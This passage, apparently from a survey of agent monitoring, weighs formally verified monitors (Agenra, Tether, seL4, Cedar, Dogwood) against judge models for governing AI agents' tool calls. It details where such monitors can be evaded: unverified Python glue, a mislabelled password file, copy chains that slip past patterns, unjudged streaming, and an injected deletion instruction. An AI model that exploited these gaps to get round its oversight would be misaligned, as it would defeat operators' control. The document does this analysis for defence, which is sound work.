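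A monitor outside the virtual machine, such as Kairos, is the hardest for the agent to alter, but this applies only to the parts that run outside. The proxy that Anthropic added to Claude Cowork runs inside the virtual machine, so it still needs protection from an agent that gains administrator rights there.

Operators also need to adjust policies for particular agents without loosening the overall limits. Millstone (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describes a boundary in front of the tools where the data's owner sets the maximum grant and each agent's policy can only narrow it. Under stated conditions, Millstone proved this and also proved that the order in which rules match makes no difference.

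### What Agenra's proof covers

A monitor that the agent can't alter may still contain mistakes. A proof in Lean can rule out a given kind of mistake for every possible input, which testing can't normally do, but only in the code that the proof covers.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a monitor with a core in Lean. In their main example, an agent may send the public fields of a private report to Alice, at most once, at the address that a company directory gives. Each call passes through several components:

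| Step | Component | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the policy into the core's format | Python | Trusted |
| Pass the proposed call to the core | Python | Trusted |
| Check the call and charge it against the quota | Lean core | Proved, apart from some basic tests and decoding |
| Run the tool with exactly the arguments checked | Python | Trusted |
| Do only what the tool's declaration lists | The tool | Trusted |
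| Record the result and where it came from | Lean core, from what Python reports | Proved, if the report is correct |

The proofs show, among other things, that the core never exceeds a quota and that each approval works only once. The core counts each call against the quota before the tool runs, and still counts it if the tool fails, so an uncertain outcome can't lead to a second send. But the theorems would still hold if the Python code passed one address to the core and another to the mail tool, which would send the report to the wrong person.

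The Python layer is also the part most vulnerable to tampering. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary around it doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. Their proofs therefore cover an agent that proposes bad calls, but not one that can run code inside the application.

The researchers' own trials of Agenra show that a proof helps little when the policy lacks a necessary rule. With Qwen as the agent and no guard, 15 of 20 fixed attacks caused the agent to send the raw report without authorization. Both Agenra and a simple handwritten guard reduced this to zero. But when the researchers replayed calls captured from the trials, Agenra allowed five that the simple guard refused. Agenra's policy required the message to be public but did not require it to come from the step that extracts the report's public fields, so unrelated public text could go to Alice.

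Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule about the text's origin, and Agenra then refused all five calls. The new rule checks only which tool produced the text, so an attacker's text could still pass through the extraction step and reach Alice unless another rule fixed that step's input.

### Seven theorems about Tether's policy

Sistla and colleagues went a step further and proved properties of a particular policy. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules plus many exceptions, which makes it hard to judge by reading. They proved seven statements about every sequence of actions that the policy allows, however long:

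1. Secret data never enter the agent's context if it held none at the start.
2. Once the agent has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it can't gain higher privileges.
3. It can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
4. Once it has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data, most of those exceptions no longer apply.
5. Secret data stay local, and sensitive data reach only local hosts and the application's own services.
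6. No data reach a blocked host.
7. If the task has a list of approved hosts, the agent can contact only those, local hosts and the application's services.

A language model either writes a proof of such a statement or looks for a sequence of actions that breaks it. Lean checks the result, so the model doesn't have to be reliable. Using a model this way makes verification practical for people who can't write Lean proofs.

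The seven theorems don't rule out a bad policy, though. The published settings label /etc/shadow, the file that holds password hashes on Linux, as "internal". The rules let internal data go to any host that isn't blocked, and the default list of approved hosts includes every host. As printed, the policy would therefore let an agent that can read this file upload it without violating any of the theorems. An operator can fix this by changing one label, but only after noticing the problem. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

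The theorems also cover only Tether's 11 abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", not the system calls that the computer carries out. The trusted base therefore includes the code that infers these actions, the program that traces system calls, the network proxy, and the file-system layer that holds changes back. It also includes the Linux kernel and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

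Sistla and colleagues tested the inference step by *fuzzing*, running a program on many randomly generated inputs. Each test starts with a random plan for moving data between files. The fuzzer works out the correct labels and verdict directly from the plan, then turns the plan into a real script. It picks a random method for each step, such as a copy command, a chain of programs or a direct transfer inside the kernel. Tether observes the script, and the fuzzer compares Tether's labels and verdict with the correct ones.

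If Tether misses a transfer, the copied file gets too low a label and a later upload of it may go through. The fuzzing and the attack trials exposed several gaps, which the researchers fixed. Fuzzing can't show that none remain, because it tests only the methods of moving data that someone thought to include.

### seL4 and Cedar as yardsticks

Full verification of running code is possible for small programs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose developers completed a machine-checked proof of its correctness in 2009. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of verified code. The whole project, including kernel design and new research, took about 25 person-years. The developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification.

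*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes later proofs that the compiled program matches the C code and that the seL4 kernel enforces access control correctly. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines, and the developers accept no change to the code until the proofs pass again. Developers of an agent monitor with such a proof would likewise have to update the proof for every new feature, and have it pass before accepting the code.

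Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies, takes a less laborious approach. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the software that makes the decisions. The developers prove properties of the first, a short, readable model in Lean. Customers run the second, a Rust program that the developers test against the model with millions of random inputs.

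| | seL4 in 2009 | Cedar in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Production code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 15,693 lines of Rust |
| What the proof covers | 7,500 lines of the C itself | A 1,673-line model |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 5,714 |
| Link between proof and production code | Proof | Random testing |

The proofs cover seven properties. For example, a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it, and Cedar refuses anything no rule permits. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing exposed 21 more. Eight of those 21 were found in tests of how Cedar reads and prints policies, which the Lean model doesn't cover.

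Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, such as one with a misspelled attribute. If the ignored rule was meant to forbid an action, that action may go through. Cedar's validator can catch such mistakes in advance if the operator runs it. Disselkoen and colleagues proved, as one of the seven properties, that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error on a well-formed request.

Amazon now applies Cedar to agents at a gateway in front of their tools. AWS, its cloud division, argues that this approach can scale only if people find the policies easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. That is a sensible test, and a Cedar rule that sets a refund limit meets it.

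By these measures, the part of a monitor that applies fixed rules is small enough to verify. Such proofs probably also take less effort now than in 2009, since language models can write them, as one did for Tether's policy. But the Linux kernel underneath, on which both ActPlane and Tether depend, has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than Anderson considered too large to analyse.

A monitor outside the virtual machine avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's kernel. seL4 can also run virtual machines, so it could separate the agent from the monitor with a much smaller trusted base. The monitor would then have to rely mainly on what leaves the virtual machine, and would lose much of the detail about what happened inside.

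### How the unit moves the complexity

Moving the check to a different unit doesn't remove the parts that have to be correct, but it changes which parts they are.

There are only a few kinds of system operations, and their meaning doesn't depend on who wrote the tool, but interpreting them is difficult. Tether traces data from process to process and ignores the routine reads that every program makes at startup. A mistake in that filter could hide a real leak. Tether also blocks some Linux mechanisms because they move data without the usual read and write calls. Each of these decisions adds trusted code that the theorems don't cover.

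A tool call needs much less interpretation. An auditor can read "send this file to Alice" and compare it with a rule, but has to trust that the tool does what its name and declaration suggest. In one test by Shivakumar and colleagues, the declaration for a tool that handled several items at once omitted some of its effects. The proved core checked the declared effects and allowed an undeclared deletion.

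AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a runtime that makes small scripts almost as easy for a monitor to interpret as tool calls. The scripts are written in a simple language that has no access to the system by itself. A script can read a log or restart a service only through operations that the runtime provides, and each operation needs permission from a Cedar policy. The monitor therefore doesn't have to infer what a script did from hundreds of system calls. But the agent can't use ordinary programs in these scripts, which rules out most software development.

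Policies with memory add stored state, which also has to be correct. Amazon's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about what the agent has already done, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. Dogwood keeps a log of events but no labels on files. Sistla and colleagues worked out what this means for the inventory scenario. A precise rule has to spell out each route by which the inventory could have reached the uploaded file. If *m* kinds of action can copy data, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

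*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. With three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a fifth copy escapes them all. Tether needs one rule, because each copy passes its label on. A simpler Dogwood rule could refuse to upload any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

A less obvious problem with quotas is that widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may delete file A once and file B once. The policy lists the permission for B first, and the monitor counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. If someone widens the permission for B to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

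Agenra can check whether a policy change keeps every earlier workflow possible. Of 51 changes the researchers wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that did and none of the 30 that didn't. Approval doesn't mean the new policy is safe, since raising the limit from one email to two also keeps every old workflow possible. Agenra can also look for forbidden sequences by searching all possible runs up to a given length. For the report task, this took 0.8 seconds for runs of up to six events and 154 seconds for runs of up to eight, so it is practical only for short workflows.

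Agenra's proofs also assume that the monitor finishes each call before it starts the next. This avoids the race in Peng's budget example, but agents that share a monitor have to wait for one another.

### Judge models and Anderson's third requirement

None of this works for rules that depend on what the user meant. In November 2026 Google released a preview of *semantic governance policies*, in which a judge model reviews each tool call that an agent's model proposes. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the judge checks that the call matches what the user asked for and complies with rules that the company writes in plain English. The judge receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the rules. Google doesn't translate the rules into a formal language.

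Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of an agent in a finance department. The only company rule restricts who may receive unreleased results. The agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. No rule mentions deletion, but the judge blocks the call because the user never asked for it. A fixed rule against all deletions would also stop the agent from deleting drafts when the user wanted it to.

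The judge partly satisfies Anderson's first two requirements. It runs at a gateway outside the agent, so the agent can't change its code, but an attacker can try to influence its verdict through the conversation, as with the judge in Kairos. Google's system also doesn't invoke the judge on streamed responses, so an operator who relies on the judge has to turn off or block streaming.

A large language model used as a judge cannot yet meet the third requirement. It has far too many parameters to analyse in the way Anderson had in mind, and nobody has a formal definition of "what the user meant" to prove it against. Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period without enforcement. Sistla and colleagues also saw Claude Code's judge give different verdicts on the same recorded run. Tests can estimate how often a judge errs on a sample of cases, but an attacker will look for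 cases outside the sample.

A judge is also a poor choice for rules that a program can check exactly. One of Google's examples forbids automatic refunds above $75. One line of code can compare a refund with that limit, and it gives the same answer every time, regardless of any argument for an exception.

### Letting the judge decide only what the rules leave open

Defenders of judge models can accept all this and still argue that the judge doesn't need verification if fixed rules limit what it can decide. Let *P* be the actions the fixed rules permit, *F* the actions they forbid, and *J* the actions the judge would approve. We can combine the rules and the judge in two ways.

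In the first, the judge can only veto. An action goes ahead if it is in

*P* ∩ *J*

Google's design works this way alongside ordinary access controls, which the judge can't override. Millstone's boundary also lets a further check refuse or hold a call that the policy has authorized. However badly the judge performs, the agent never gets more than *P*. The judge can still be manipulated, which removes a layer of protection, or be overcautious and block useful work.

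In the second, the judge decides the cases that the rules leave open, as in Kairos. An action goes ahead if it is in

(*P* ∪ *J*) \ *F*

Nothing in *F* goes through, whatever the judge does. Developers can prove this without knowing anything about the model, because the program that combines the verdicts is tiny. The judge also runs less often, since the rules settle the clear cases first.

This reply works, but the guarantee is only as broad as *F*. If the operator forbids just a few disasters, nearly every harmful action is left to the judge, and the proof covers none of those actions. A long list of forbidden actions makes the guarantee broader but takes away the flexibility the operator wanted from a judge. The veto has a similar weakness if *P* is very broad, as it is for an agent with an unrestricted shell.

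Sistla and colleagues suggest using a model differently to handle attacks that depend on meaning, such as a malicious edit to a permitted file. A trusted classifier would read the content and report an abstract action, and the fixed policy would decide whether to allow it. This would let the rules cover more kinds of harm, but it would put the classifier in the trusted base. If the classifier mistook a malicious edit for a harmless one, the policy would apply its rules to the wrong action. A classifier that can only add restrictions to what Tether already infers would be safer, because its mistakes could never loosen the existing policy.
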